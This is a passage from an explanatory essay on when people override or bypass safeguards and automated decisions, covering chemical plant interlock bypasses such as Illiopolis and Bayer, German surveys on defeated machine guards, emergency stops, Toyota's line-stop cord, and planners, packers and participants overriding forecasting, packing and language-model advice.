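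Asking for permission might have saved the operator, but only if the supervisor had asked the right question. A supervisor who heard that the valve on D306 was stuck would naturally have thought about D306, and might have wondered why an empty reactor needed an emergency hose. But to discover the mistake, somebody had to read the number on the panel or notice that the reactor in front of the operator was under pressure. The operator had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power without epistemic access: he could open the valve, but he didn't know he was at the wrong reactor.

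### Twelve years of warnings

The industry had long known that people drain the wrong reactor. The mistake killed four people at a PVC plant in Japan in 1961 and one in New Jersey in 1966.

In 1992 a Borden team reviewed the hazards at Illiopolis and recommended that a supervisor personally approve and witness every interlock bypass, and that a system requiring a supervisor's key replace the emergency air hose. Borden adopted neither recommendation. In 1999 another Borden team considered what would happen if someone emptied a running reactor by mistake, as had already happened at least once. The team foresaw fire and injuries but accepted the interlock, written procedures and training as sufficient protection. Neither team examined the cleaning procedure, where the fatal mistake arose.

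In June 2003 an operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, opened the hatch of a reactor that needed cleaning, then went downstairs and stopped at the wrong reactor, the one next to it. He unbolted a cover and opened the drain valve, releasing about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride. He couldn't close the valve, so he got out and told his supervisor, who switched the valve to remote operation and closed it from the control room. The gas dispersed without igniting, partly through luck. The supervisor's intervention is a good example of an override that lowers risk, because it moved the reactor towards a safe state, did not depend on knowing why the valve was open, and did not require anyone to walk into the gas.

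Managers at Illiopolis heard about the accident and took no action. They thought their plant was different because its bottom valves had interlocks and Baton Rouge's did not. But operators at Illiopolis could bypass the interlocks. In February 2004 one of them did so without permission and mistakenly transferred the contents of a running reactor to a tank, which vented vinyl chloride to the atmosphere.

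This time the company retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass to prevent unauthorised use. Staff met several times but were still discussing the design when the fatal explosion happened, 22 days after the deadline. In the meantime they could have locked the hoses away. That would have made the emergency transfer slower or impossible for a few weeks, but the relief devices would still have protected the reactors.

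### What an interlock is worth if people can bypass it

Process engineers often describe protection as a set of layers, each a device or action that can stop an accident by itself once something has gone wrong. A layer's probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the chance that it will not work when needed. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the average PFD can also be read as the fraction of time the safety function is out of action.

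In a layer of protection analysis, engineers multiply the frequency of the triggering event by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD). If an operator tries to open the bottom valve of a running reactor once in ten years, and the interlock fails 1 time in 100, a release will happen about once in 1,000 years. Adding a second layer that fails 1 time in 10 would reduce that to about once in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if each layer is independent of the other layers and of the triggering event.

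A bypassed layer always fails. Bridges and Massello (2025), in *Using IE and IPL Failure Rates to Establish Maximum Out of Service*, account for this with a simple average. If *b* is the share of time for which the layer is bypassed and *p* is its PFD the rest of the time, its overall PFD is

*b* + (1 − *b*)·*p*.

If an interlock fails 1 time in 100 and is bypassed 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, the chance that it won't work when needed is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6 in 100. The release then happens once in about 170 years instead of once in 1,000. An interlock ten times as reliable would barely help, because with the same bypassing it would still fail about 5 times in 100.

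Bridges and Massello use the formula to limit how long a layer can be out of service. A layer that fails 1 time in 100 can be out for about 8 days a year before its PFD roughly triples, and one that fails 1 time in 1,000 for only about 19 hours. They also tell plants never to bypass two layers that protect against the same accident at once. Suppose a plant has two interlocks, each failing 1 time in 100 and each bypassed 5% of the time. Both fail together about 1 time in 900 if the bypasses never overlap, but about 1 time in 20 if the plant always bypasses them together.

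For the interlock at Illiopolis, however, the formula gives a far too favourable answer. If operators had used the hose for ten minutes a year, *b* would be about 0.00002 and the PFD would still be 1 in 100. The calculation treats it as a coincidence when a bypass and a dangerous demand occur together. At Illiopolis one mistake produced both. An operator at the wrong reactor tried the valve, found that it would not open, and for that reason reached for the hose. The number that matters is the share of such occasions, *q*, on which the operator uses the hose, and the PFD becomes

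*q* + (1 − *q*)·*p*.

If operators did so half the time, the interlock would fail about 50 times in 100, and the release would happen about once in 20 years. The true value of *q* is unknown, because an operator who noticed his mistake and walked away would have left no record. But operators bypassed the interlock in both 2004 accidents.

Connecting the air hose bypassed the interlock and also opened the valve, so it was the event that started the accident. By contrast, taping over the guard switch of a press exposes the operator to danger but causes no injury until a hand and the tool meet. The CSB concludes that a layer of protection analysis would probably have rejected the interlock because the bypass was easy to use, poorly controlled and impossible to trace. The rule about the supervisor's permission would not have counted either, since a procedure depends on the same people whose errors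 it is meant to catch. Without these two, there was no layer to prevent a release after an operator took a wrong turn at the bottom of the stairs.

### A bypass that became routine

At Illiopolis, an operator misused a bypass meant for emergencies, whereas some operators at the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, bypassed an interlock as a normal part of starting up. The plant broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in a vessel of hot solvent. The breakdown gives off heat, so the operators had to fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it to 135 °C before feeding in the waste. At that temperature the methomyl decomposed as it arrived and could not build up. The interlock kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough.

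According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), operators found that the heater reached only about 130 °C. Some of them bypassed the interlock and let the reaction supply the last few degrees, which had worked before. On 28 August 2008 they bypassed it again, but nobody had filled the vessel with solvent or heated it. From about 4 a.m., waste containing up to nearly twice the usual concentration of methomyl flowed into the almost empty vessel. The night crew did not mention this at the 6 a.m. handover. The vessel exploded at 10:33 that evening and fatally injured two workers the control room had sent to find out why the pressure was rising.

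The earlier successes were evidence only for a vessel full of solvent at 130 °C. The operators needed the interlock to tolerate temperatures five or ten degrees too low, but the bypass disabled it at every temperature. If Bayer had repaired the heater, or slightly lowered the interlock's temperature setting after checking that this was safe, the operators would have had no reason to bypass the interlock, and it would have kept the feed out of a cold vessel.

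Accounts differ on how much management at Bayer CropScience knew. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), the board's investigations manager said that crews had bypassed the interlock before "with managers' knowledge". The full report describes management as too far removed from the process to know. But it also says that supervisors commonly left their passwords logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome safety systems during a startup. The people closest to the control room probably knew about the bypasses, but those who could have paid for a better heater probably did not.

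In its 2005 hazard review, Bayer had assumed that the interlock would be in service. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under an earlier owner, investigators had already recommended revising the procedures for bypassing interlocks during startup. After the 2008 accident, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked Bayer to consider intentional bypassing in its hazard reviews. The company had updated the reviews for all its American plants by March 2017, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017).

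### Designing a bypass for emergencies

After the explosion at Illiopolis, Formosa's three other PVC plants began to require a written permit for every interlock bypass. A manager must sign the permit, and staff must identify other safeguards and reassess the bypass every 24 hours. The CSB believes such a policy, combined with physical control over the air hoses, would probably have prevented the accident.

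A permit suits a planned repair, but in a runaway reaction the operators may have only minutes, and at Kuraray the paperwork helped to keep a useful valve shut. An emergency bypass has to be quick for someone in a real emergency and difficult for someone who has made a mistake. A permit slows both equally, so the design has to use something that differs between the two situations.

Instruments can detect that difference immediately. In a real emergency at Illiopolis, the reactor's pressure would have been abnormally high, with the transfer valve open and the drain valve shut. At reactor D310, the batch was running normally and the drain valve was open. A bypass that worked only with the drain valve shut would have prevented the explosion without interfering with the emergency transfer. Preventing the February release, which went through the transfer valve, would also have required a check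 for abnormally high pressure. Because a pressure sensor can fail, people would still need a way to override that check, and a second person is most useful for that decision.

The second person needs separate information. Formosa's plant in Delaware City had put two locks on the bottom valve of every reactor, with one key held by the cleaning operator and the other by the control room operator. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key, and the cleaner went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. Both operators had agreed to the action, but the control room operator didn't know which reactor the cleaner was at, and the cleaner was mistaken about it. The locks would have been much safer if the control room operator had first asked for the number on the panel and checked that reactor's pressure, or if each key had worked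 on only one reactor.

Other people also need to see that a bypass is in use. If an alarm had alerted the operators upstairs that somebody had forced open the bottom valve of D310, they might have realised that they could not stop the release from where they were, and left. A record of each bypass would also have shown managers how often operators used the hose. The Illiopolis plant had the same weakness in other safety systems. A toggle switch could disable the gas detectors, and only the switch's position showed that they were off. Workers could also leave wooden blocks in the water-spray system after maintenance, which would keep it from starting.

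A time limit on the bypass would not have helped at D310, which began to empty as soon as the valve opened, but it could have made a great difference at Bayer. Waste flowed in there at about 1.5 gallons a minute, and by early evening the vessel held about 1,300 gallons. AIChE recommends a timer that automatically restores a bypassed safeguard. If the bypass had expired after half an hour and the interlock had then closed the feed valve, the vessel would have contained about 45 gallons. During an emergency transfer, however, a valve that closes halfway through could cut the reactor off from the extra space and cooling it needs. In that case, the valve should stay open when the time limit ends, but an alarm should sound and the operators should have to decide again.

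## Defeated machine guards in German factories, and the emergency stop

Borden added the air hose at Illiopolis for emergencies, but people also bypass safeguards to do ordinary work, such as clearing a jam or adjusting a tool. Safety engineers call this "defeating" the safeguard. German accident statistics do not cover it, so Germany's statutory accident insurers have twice asked safety specialists how common it is.

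### What 839 people estimated

DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's social accident insurers, published the newer survey's results in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024). The survey ran from 2020 to 2022. Its 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated on average that 27.2% of the machines in their companies had a defeated safeguard. This included 17.2% on which people disabled the safeguard for a particular task and then restored it, and 10% on which it stayed disabled for all tasks.

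A permanent defeat also endangers people who don't know about it. *PHI AUL Unfall 35*, a German slide presentation, describes an accident in which a milling machine started unexpectedly and injured a temporary worker. A switch on the safety door should have prevented this, but somebody had defeated it. The worker did not know this and had no way of seeing it, but his superiors had evidently tolerated it for some time. The worker broke several ribs, injured a lung and was off work for about 11 months.

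People most often defeat movable guards, such as doors with an interlock. In the survey, 45.4% of respondents said that these guards were defeated frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

These figures are survey respondents' estimates, not results from machine inspections. DGUV advertised the survey at trade fairs, in journals and on social media, and the respondents selected themselves. One invitation, Hofmann's *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (2022), told readers that defeated safeguards cause around a quarter of accidents at stationary machines before asking for their assessment. People who had seen a bad case were probably more inclined to answer, which would raise the estimate. But a safety specialist may never hear about a guard that an operator disables for ten minutes on the night shift, which would lower it. The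 27.2% also appears to be an average over respondents rather than machines, so a workshop with five machines may count as much as a factory with 500.

### Has it become less common?

The often-quoted figure of 37% comes from the insurers' earlier study, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), by HVBG, a predecessor of DGUV. The two surveys asked about different things, so the drop from 37% to 27% does not necessarily show progress.

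| | Earlier survey (2004) | Newer survey (2020–22) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| What they estimated | Share of safeguards | Share of machines |
| Defeated permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Defeated temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) gives the earlier split between permanent and temporary defeats, and it too refers to protective devices. However, the insurers' own DGUV press release mistakenly presented the 37% as a share of all stationary industrial machines, which makes the two totals look comparable.

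The wood and metalworking firms in the newer survey are the closest match to the 2004 sample, and respondents there estimated that 39.6% of machines had defeated guards. This does not show that defeating has increased either, because counting machines usually gives a higher percentage than counting guards. If a machine has three guards and one is defeated, that is a third of its guards but one whole machine. Most respondents (57.3%) believed that defeating had declined over the previous ten years, and 18.5% believed it had increased. The majority may be right, but the two surveys' totals are not evidence of a decline.

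### When the boss knows

Of the respondents, 50.7% said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in their company, and only 16.9% could rule this out. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% where managers did not. Accidents caused by defeated safeguards were reported by 36.8% of respondents where managers tolerated the practice and 17.9% where they did not.

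DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence on whether workers defeat machine guards. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, describes the link as statistically significant and calls superiors the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to defeat. An operator who sees the foreman walk past a disabled guard without comment will reasonably assume that disabling it is allowed.

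But the link could also run the other way. The survey asked whether a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard, and a superior is more likely to come across one in a factory that has many. An accident also brings the matter to management's attention. Company size may explain part of the link too, since respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees reported both more defeating and more superiors who knew about it. The breakdown by size needs caution, however, because DGUV says that everyone who found defeating at least sometimes acceptable (18.6% of respondents) came from these small firms, which supplied only 14% of respondents.

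Managers can face criminal penalties for tolerating defeated guards. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) cites a fatal accident at a glass-grinding machine from which somebody had removed a light barrier. A court imposed a prison sentence and a fine on the management for grossly negligent homicide because the managers had tolerated the removal.

### Ten thousand accidents a year?

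EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, cites the newer survey for the claim that defeated safeguards cause about 10,000 injuries a year. IBF Solutions' *Defeating of safeguards*, an article by a vendor of safety software, gives "up to 10,000". The survey's published results contain no such number, and its questions could not have produced one. Respondents reported whether an accident or near accident had ever happened in their company, and 25.7% said that an accident had.

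The figure probably goes back to 2004, when respondents to the earlier survey believed, on average, that defeating guards caused about a quarter of accidents. Otto repeated the proportion in an interview in SiBe-Report's *Ein großes Dankeschön an alle Sicherheitsbeauftragten!* (2022), this time for accidents at stationary machines. If there were 40,000 such accidents a year, a quarter would be 10,000. But the 2006 DGUV study lists almost 677,000 machine accidents between 1996 and 2000, and a quarter of those would be more than 30,000 a year. In its own guidance, DGUV says only that the number is probably several thousand.

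The guidance also describes the same quarter of accidents in two ways within one paragraph, as caused by defeating safeguards and as happening at machines with a defeated safeguard. These descriptions imply different risks. Suppose 27% of machines have a defeated safeguard and all machines run equally often. If a quarter of accidents merely happen at these machines, they are no more dangerous than the rest. If defeating safeguards causes a quarter of accidents, and the other accidents are spread evenly over all machines, a machine with a defeated safeguard has more than twice as many accidents as an intact one.

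For the 2006 study, inspectors examined 202 defeated safeguards and found that 27 accidents and 13 near accidents had occurred at the affected machines. They could not attribute all of these to the defeat, and they had no machines with intact safeguards for comparison. Defeating guards does cause injuries, as the temporary worker's case shows, but nobody has measured how many.

### Why people defeat guards

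Respondents to the newer survey said people most often defeat safeguards to find and clear faults (63.3%), set up and adjust the machine (52.1%) and repair it (51.1%). Workers may need to watch the machine closely while it moves during all of these jobs. If it can move only with the guard shut, and the guard hides the tool, they cannot do the job as the designer intended.

According to DGUV, people defeat a safeguard when they see an advantage in doing so, often because the machine has no suitable operating mode for a task they have to do. The inspections partly support this. Among machines with safeguards defeated for automatic operation or for setup, about 30 to 40% offered no safe way to do the work. Most of these machines were not old, since 58% dated from 1995 or later.

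On the other 60 to 70%, a safe method did exist, but workers may have found it too slow or awkward. About a quarter of the operators named faster work and higher output as the benefit of defeating the guard. A special mode that triples the time needed to clear a jam may therefore go unused. In Britain, *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013) summarises research for the HSE that reached similar conclusions about computer-controlled machine tools. Operators found many guards impractical, complained that they could not see the work, and had trouble with unusually shaped parts. The study was small and qualitative, but it adds independent support because it used different methods in another country.

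Operators also see less danger than inspectors do. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the hazard from the defeated safeguard at 2.5 on average and inspectors rated it at 4.2. Only 7% of operators felt unsafe at the machine. An operator who has reached past an open guard a thousand times without injury has some evidence that the risk per reach is small. But if the chance of injury is 1 in 10,000 per reach, an operator who reaches in 20 times a day is more likely than not to be injured within about 350 working days.

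The danger grows when people leave a guard disabled after finishing the job they disabled it for. In 69% of cases where somebody had defeated a safeguard for a particular operating state, it stayed defeated during automatic operation. If setup takes 15 minutes of an eight-hour shift, leaving the guard disabled for the whole shift makes the unprotected period 32 times as long.

### Safer ways to do the same work

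Machines usually meet the European conditions for a special operating mode, described earlier with the bracket press, through reduced speed, a hold-to-run control and an enabling device.

With a hold-to-run control, the machine moves only while the operator keeps the control pressed. An enabling device is an additional switch that permits movement but does not start it. It often has three positions, and the machine can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the machine, because a frightened person may do either.

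Reduced speed gives the operator more time to react. Suppose a tool moves at one metre per second and the operator needs 0.8 seconds to notice a problem and let go. The tool travels 80 cm before it begins to stop. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests, as an example, reducing the speed to a quarter. The tool would then travel 20 cm, and its moving parts would carry a sixteenth of the energy. Low speed does not suit every job, because some faults, such as a vibration, may appear only at full speed. In those cases, a clearer window or a camera may be more useful.

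Designers can look for these problems before the machine is built. ISO 14119, the international standard on guard interlocks, includes a method for assessing the incentive to defeat them. The assessor lists the tasks people perform at the machine in each operating mode, asks whether they can do each task with the safeguard in place, and notes what they would gain by defeating it, such as faster work or a better view. DGUV offers a web application for this assessment.

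The ISO 14119-inspired tool extends the method to 72 possible incentives, including poor supervision and lack of training, and researchers tried it in four companies. At one company, a discharge conveyor stood inside an enclosure with an interlock. The tool rated the probability of bypassing this interlock as high for clearing jams but moderate for the weekly cleaning. At another, workers could monitor a wire-stranding machine from outside its enclosure, and the assessment found no incentive to bypass the interlock. These ratings are judgements rather than measured frequencies. They are most useful for identifying which task needs a better solution, and the researchers recommend involving the operators, who know where the guard gets in the way.

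Plants can also add an operating mode to a machine they already own. Some may hesitate because a company that substantially modifies a machine can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. According to DGUV's guidance, adding a mode that lowers the risk does not usually count as a substantial modification.

When the newer survey asked what would help, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery and controls that detect when a guard has been defeated. The next most common choice was a clear commitment by management, at 66.9%, while 48.8% wanted tougher action against offenders. Punishment makes sense when somebody ignores a workable method. But if a machine cannot be set up with its guard shut, a ban without a new operating mode means the operator must either break the rule or leave the job undone.

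### What an emergency stop can do

An emergency stop should take as little effort as possible to use. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the function to be available at all times and in every operating mode, and a single action must trigger it. Like the European rules described earlier, the standard gives the stop priority and does not let the machine restart merely because somebody releases the button. The familiar red button on a yellow background also comes from the standard. (European law extends the duty to provide a stop to certain AI systems, as a later section explains.)

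Under the standard, designers may use an emergency stop to supplement guards but not to replace them. A guard protects people even when they haven't noticed the danger, whereas a stop button works only if somebody recognises the danger, can reach the button and presses it in time.

*PHI AUL Unfall 12*, another German accident presentation, shows how each of these can fail. A worker had started a machine that tests the strength of materials. When she bent down to pick up something she had dropped, a fast-turning spindle caught her hair and pulled it in. Trapped, she could no longer reach the controls or the emergency stop, and the machine tore off part of her scalp.

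A button within reach might not have saved her either. For example, a spindle 5 cm thick turning ten times a second winds up about 1.6 metres of hair per second. Hair 40 cm long would be wound up in a quarter of a second, before most people could react. A cover over the spindle would have kept the hair out without anyone having to react.

Emergency stops are still worth having because they can limit an injury and let a colleague intervene. They also cover dangers that the designer did not foresee and that may have no guard, such as a part working loose.

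### When a sudden stop adds danger

Some machines stop faster if the power stays on. A heavy grinding wheel may coast for minutes without power, but its motor could brake it in seconds. ISO 13850 therefore permits two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts power to the drives immediately, and the other cuts it only after the drives have brought the machine to a standstill. The second kind suits the grinding wheel, provided that the braking system is reliable enough.

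Stopping a machine abruptly can also leave a person trapped in it. If a pair of rollers has caught somebody's hand, stopping them prevents further injury, but rescuers then have to open the rollers or turn them back. Under the standard, an emergency stop must therefore not impair the release of trapped people. A crane that stops abruptly may set its load swinging towards people who were standing clear of it.

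On a linked line, designers must also decide how much each button stops. If it stops only the nearest machine, the one before it may keep pushing parts into a blocked space. If it stops everything, it may switch off the fans that remove solvent vapour from a drying oven, and the vapour can then build up to an explosive concentration. The person pressing the button cannot be expected to think about this. The designer has to decide beforehand which equipment stops and which keeps running, so that pressing the button is the right thing to do in any emergency.

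### Authority to stop the line

In Toyota's production system, workers can also stop the assembly line over a defect that endangers nobody at the plant. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, which lights a signal and calls the team leader. The line keeps moving, and if the two of them solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point at the end of the work area, the leader cancels the call. Otherwise the line stops at that point, after the other workers have finished their tasks.

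This lets workers raise a doubt with little disruption. Mishina's 1992 case study for Harvard Business School, *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.*, reported that an assembly worker at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and that typically one of those calls stopped the line.

Together, stops still cause a large loss of output. When the Georgetown line went from running about 95% of the time to 85%, the plant lost some 45 cars a shift, roughly one for each minute of stoppage, and had to make them up in overtime.

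Whether a stop is worth this depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a worker suspects that a tool is leaving bolts loose. Stopping for a minute to check costs one unit. If the suspicion is right and nobody stops, 60 cars will leave with loose bolts over the next hour, and repairing each car will cost 0.2 units, or 12 in all. The stop is therefore worthwhile if such suspicions are right more than one time in 12. If a loose bolt could injure a driver, a far weaker suspicion would justify stopping.

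Under a good policy, then, most stops may turn out to be unnecessary. A supervisor who judges workers by whether each stop uncovered a fault will teach them to wait until they are certain. Workers also have reason to hesitate because everyone can see who stopped the line and for how long, while a defect that never reaches a customer leaves little trace.

*How to Change a Culture* (2010), by Shook, who worked for Toyota at the time of the events, describes a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, where stopping the line had been practically forbidden. General Motors closed the plant, and in 1984 it reopened as a joint venture with Toyota. Workers were now allowed to stop the line and received help when they called for it. Most of them had worked at the old plant, yet within about a year its quality went from the worst in General Motors to the best. The new management also changed the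 training, the work organisation and its relations with the union, so the improvement does not show how much letting workers stop the line achieved by itself.

Even Toyota did not always stop the line for a defect. In Mishina's account, the Georgetown plant had a run of defective seats, and workers pulled the cord when they found one. But the team leader then tagged the car and let it continue down the line with the bad seat in it, because waiting for a replacement would have stopped production for too long. The plant repaired the cars afterwards, and they began to fill an overflow car park. This was a defensible way to handle a seat already known to be faulty, since the tag kept the car from reaching a customer, but it also reduced the pressure to find out why the seats kept arriving with defects.

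## Planners and packers who change the algorithm's instructions

When a worker at Toyota's Georgetown plant stopped the line over a suspected defect, it was often hard to say what would have happened otherwise. Changes to a demand forecast are easier to judge. If the software forecasts sales of 600 units and a planner raises it to 650, the company can compare both numbers with actual sales at the end of the month.

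Such comparisons can test a common argument for letting people override planning software: people sometimes have information the software lacks. *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms* calls this insight and defines it as private information relevant to the task but unavailable to the computer. For instance, a planner may have heard that a big customer is about to close a factory.

### Small and large changes to a forecast

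*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. At each company, software forecast demand for every product from past sales, and planners could then change the result. Small changes often made forecasts less accurate, while larger ones tended to improve them.

Many of the small changes probably had little to do with information. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that planners sometimes tweaked a forecast just to show they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings changed more of the early forecasts than the later ones, when they were tired and felt they had done enough.

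Planners who make a large change risk senior managers noticing if it goes wrong, so Fildes and Goodwin think they make one only when they have good reason to, and hedge with a small change when their information is unreliable. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier working paper, the same team checked how often planners at least chose the right direction. "Large" here means above the median for that company and direction.

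| Planners' changes | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

A change improves a forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it should be. If the software forecasts 600 and sales are 700, any number between 600 and 800 is an improvement, but 850 is worse than no change. Small changes seldom overshoot that far, so they do harm mainly by going in the wrong direction, as nearly half of the manufacturers' small upward changes did.

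Upward changes were the main problem. When the manufacturers' planners lowered a forecast, its average error fell from 46.9% to 26.6% of actual sales. When they raised one, the average error rose from 29.1% to 39.6%. The median error fell slightly, so the typical upward change helped a little, but some very bad ones outweighed the gains. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

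The manufacturers' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points overall. Fildes and Goodwin write that a ban on upward changes would have increased this reduction to more than 20 points, but that figure seems to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. The reduction would have been about 9 points when averaged over all the forecasts they changed.

The researchers used the size of a change as a stand-in for the reliability of the information behind it, without measuring how much planners knew. But large changes might do better for other reasons. A planner may make one because the software's forecast is obviously wrong, which takes no private information to see. The retailer's software, for example, was less accurate than repeating the previous week's sales. In any case, telling planners to make bigger changes would not give them better information.

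Upward changes by the retailer's planners doubled the average error, but the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover almost any demand, rather than the most likely demand. They still called the result a forecast, so colleagues could easily mistake it for the most likely demand.

### A failing press and an old habit

Suppose the scheduling software on the bracket line assigns an urgent job to press A, the faster of two presses. A fitter has just told the scheduler that a worn bearing gives press A an even chance of breaking down during the job. The software has no record of the wear and uses the normal risk of 1%. A breakdown would delay the job by ten hours, and moving it to press B would delay it by two.

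At a risk of 1%, leaving the job on press A loses 0.1 hours on average, so the software's plan is right for the data it has. At 50%, leaving it there loses an average of five hours, and the scheduler saves a net three hours by moving it. Moving the job saves time on average whenever the risk is above 20%.

Another scheduler moves every urgent job to press B because press A broke down twice in one month years ago. The plant has since repaired press A, and the risk is back to 1%. Each move now loses two hours to avoid an expected delay of 0.1 hours. With one urgent job a week, the habit wastes nearly 100 hours a year. The scheduler may never find out, because running a job on press B doesn't show how it would have gone on press A.

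Both overrides look the same in the software's log, but the first scheduler would go back to press A as soon as somebody replaced the bearing. Asking schedulers for a reason with each change helps tell the two apart. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons for forecast changes, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. The first scheduler should also enter the fault in the software, which will otherwise keep assigning jobs to press A, including on shifts when nobody knows about the bearing.

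People often fail to separate what they know from their hunches. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), online participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with the same weights whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. For example, someone who expects sales of 140 when the algorithm predicts 100 might settle on 120. That is too low if the person knows about a promotion that will raise sales to 140, and too high if the 140 was only a hunch and the algorithm is right.

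This habit increased prediction errors by 20% to 61%. Showing participants which information the algorithm used cut errors by 25%, and teaching them to depart from its prediction only because of information it lacked cut them by 34%. Knowing what the software already accounts for also helps people avoid counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of this mistake called correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping sources as independent. For example, a planner might lower a forecast because of last month's poor sales when the software has already lowered it for the same reason.

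Field evidence from retail fits the distinction between knowledge and habit. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* found that merchants' overrides at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. The software presumably has less sales history for newer products, so a merchant's knowledge is more useful. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who constantly postponed recommended orders and rushed to order when the system recommended none. Such a regular pattern looks more like habit than a response to news about particular products.

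Production planners can also make a poor plan despite having useful information. DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes a large manufacturer whose planners used spreadsheets and manual overrides to coordinate production across several continents, although no one person saw all the constraints. For example, the scheduler who knows about the bearing in press A may not know that press B is waiting for a tool. The account covers only one manufacturer, and DeJans works for a company that sells optimisation software. The measured effects above come from forecasts and stock decisions, so applying them to production schedules or machine settings is an extrapolation.

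### Packers who take a bigger box

At Alibaba's warehouses in China, an algorithm tells packers which box to use for each order and how to arrange the items. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box. This increased packing time.

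The researchers distinguish two reasons for departing from the instructions. Sometimes packers have information the algorithm lacks and a better solution. At other times they are unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. Miller (2020) explains in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that this can happen when an order contains many items or oddly shaped ones. The items may fit into the small box in theory, but finding the right arrangement takes longer than fetching a bigger box.

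Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to recommend a larger box for these packages. They tested the new algorithm for two weeks in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, randomly assigning each order to the old or the new version. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Larger boxes cost more, but Miller reports that the time saved is worth more than the extra material and that Alibaba could save over $2.6 million a year.

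With the old algorithm, workers had moved only about 30% of the targeted packages to a larger box. The new algorithm must therefore have used larger boxes for many packages that didn't need them. It still saved time overall, because a slightly oversized box wastes little.

Packers could override both algorithms, so the experiment does not show whether Alibaba would do better or worse if it did not let them change the box. Its main lesson is that a company can learn from overrides even when the worker's choice is not the best one in theory. If packers keep rejecting a certain kind of instruction, the software may be based on a wrong assumption about the items or the work.

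### Ordering stock with a language model's advice

Software that can interpret unusual events might leave people with less to correct. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* with 69 participants in a classroom. Participants played up to three rounds of a stock-ordering game based on real clothing sales. Each round covered many ordering periods for one product, and the kind of support changed from round to round. The researchers randomised which kind of support went with which product.

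The conventional optimiser in the game was a formula that estimated demand from past sales, set a target for total stock and subtracted what was already on hand or on order. The language model received the formula's recommendation and could change it. Scores are profit as a share of the ideal, in which the shop meets all demand and has no leftover stock.

| Who decided | Average score |
| --- | --- |
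| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

People improved on the formula, and did better still with the language model's advice. People working with the model outperformed the model alone only when they made each final decision. Giving the model occasional guidance brought no visible benefit, perhaps because a person who spots a problem must wait for the next pause and then explain it in words.

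In one of the games, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as on their way and ordered too little. For example, if the target was 300 units and the shop had 100 in stock and 200 in a lost shipment, the formula would order nothing. The language model also sometimes failed to account for the lost orders, and participants then ordered more than the model recommended. They also ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended in summer and more towards autumn.

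These participants had little or no private information, because the language model received the same product descriptions, dates and order history. They added value by noticing things the model had missed. So an override can be useful without private information if the person and the system make different mistakes.

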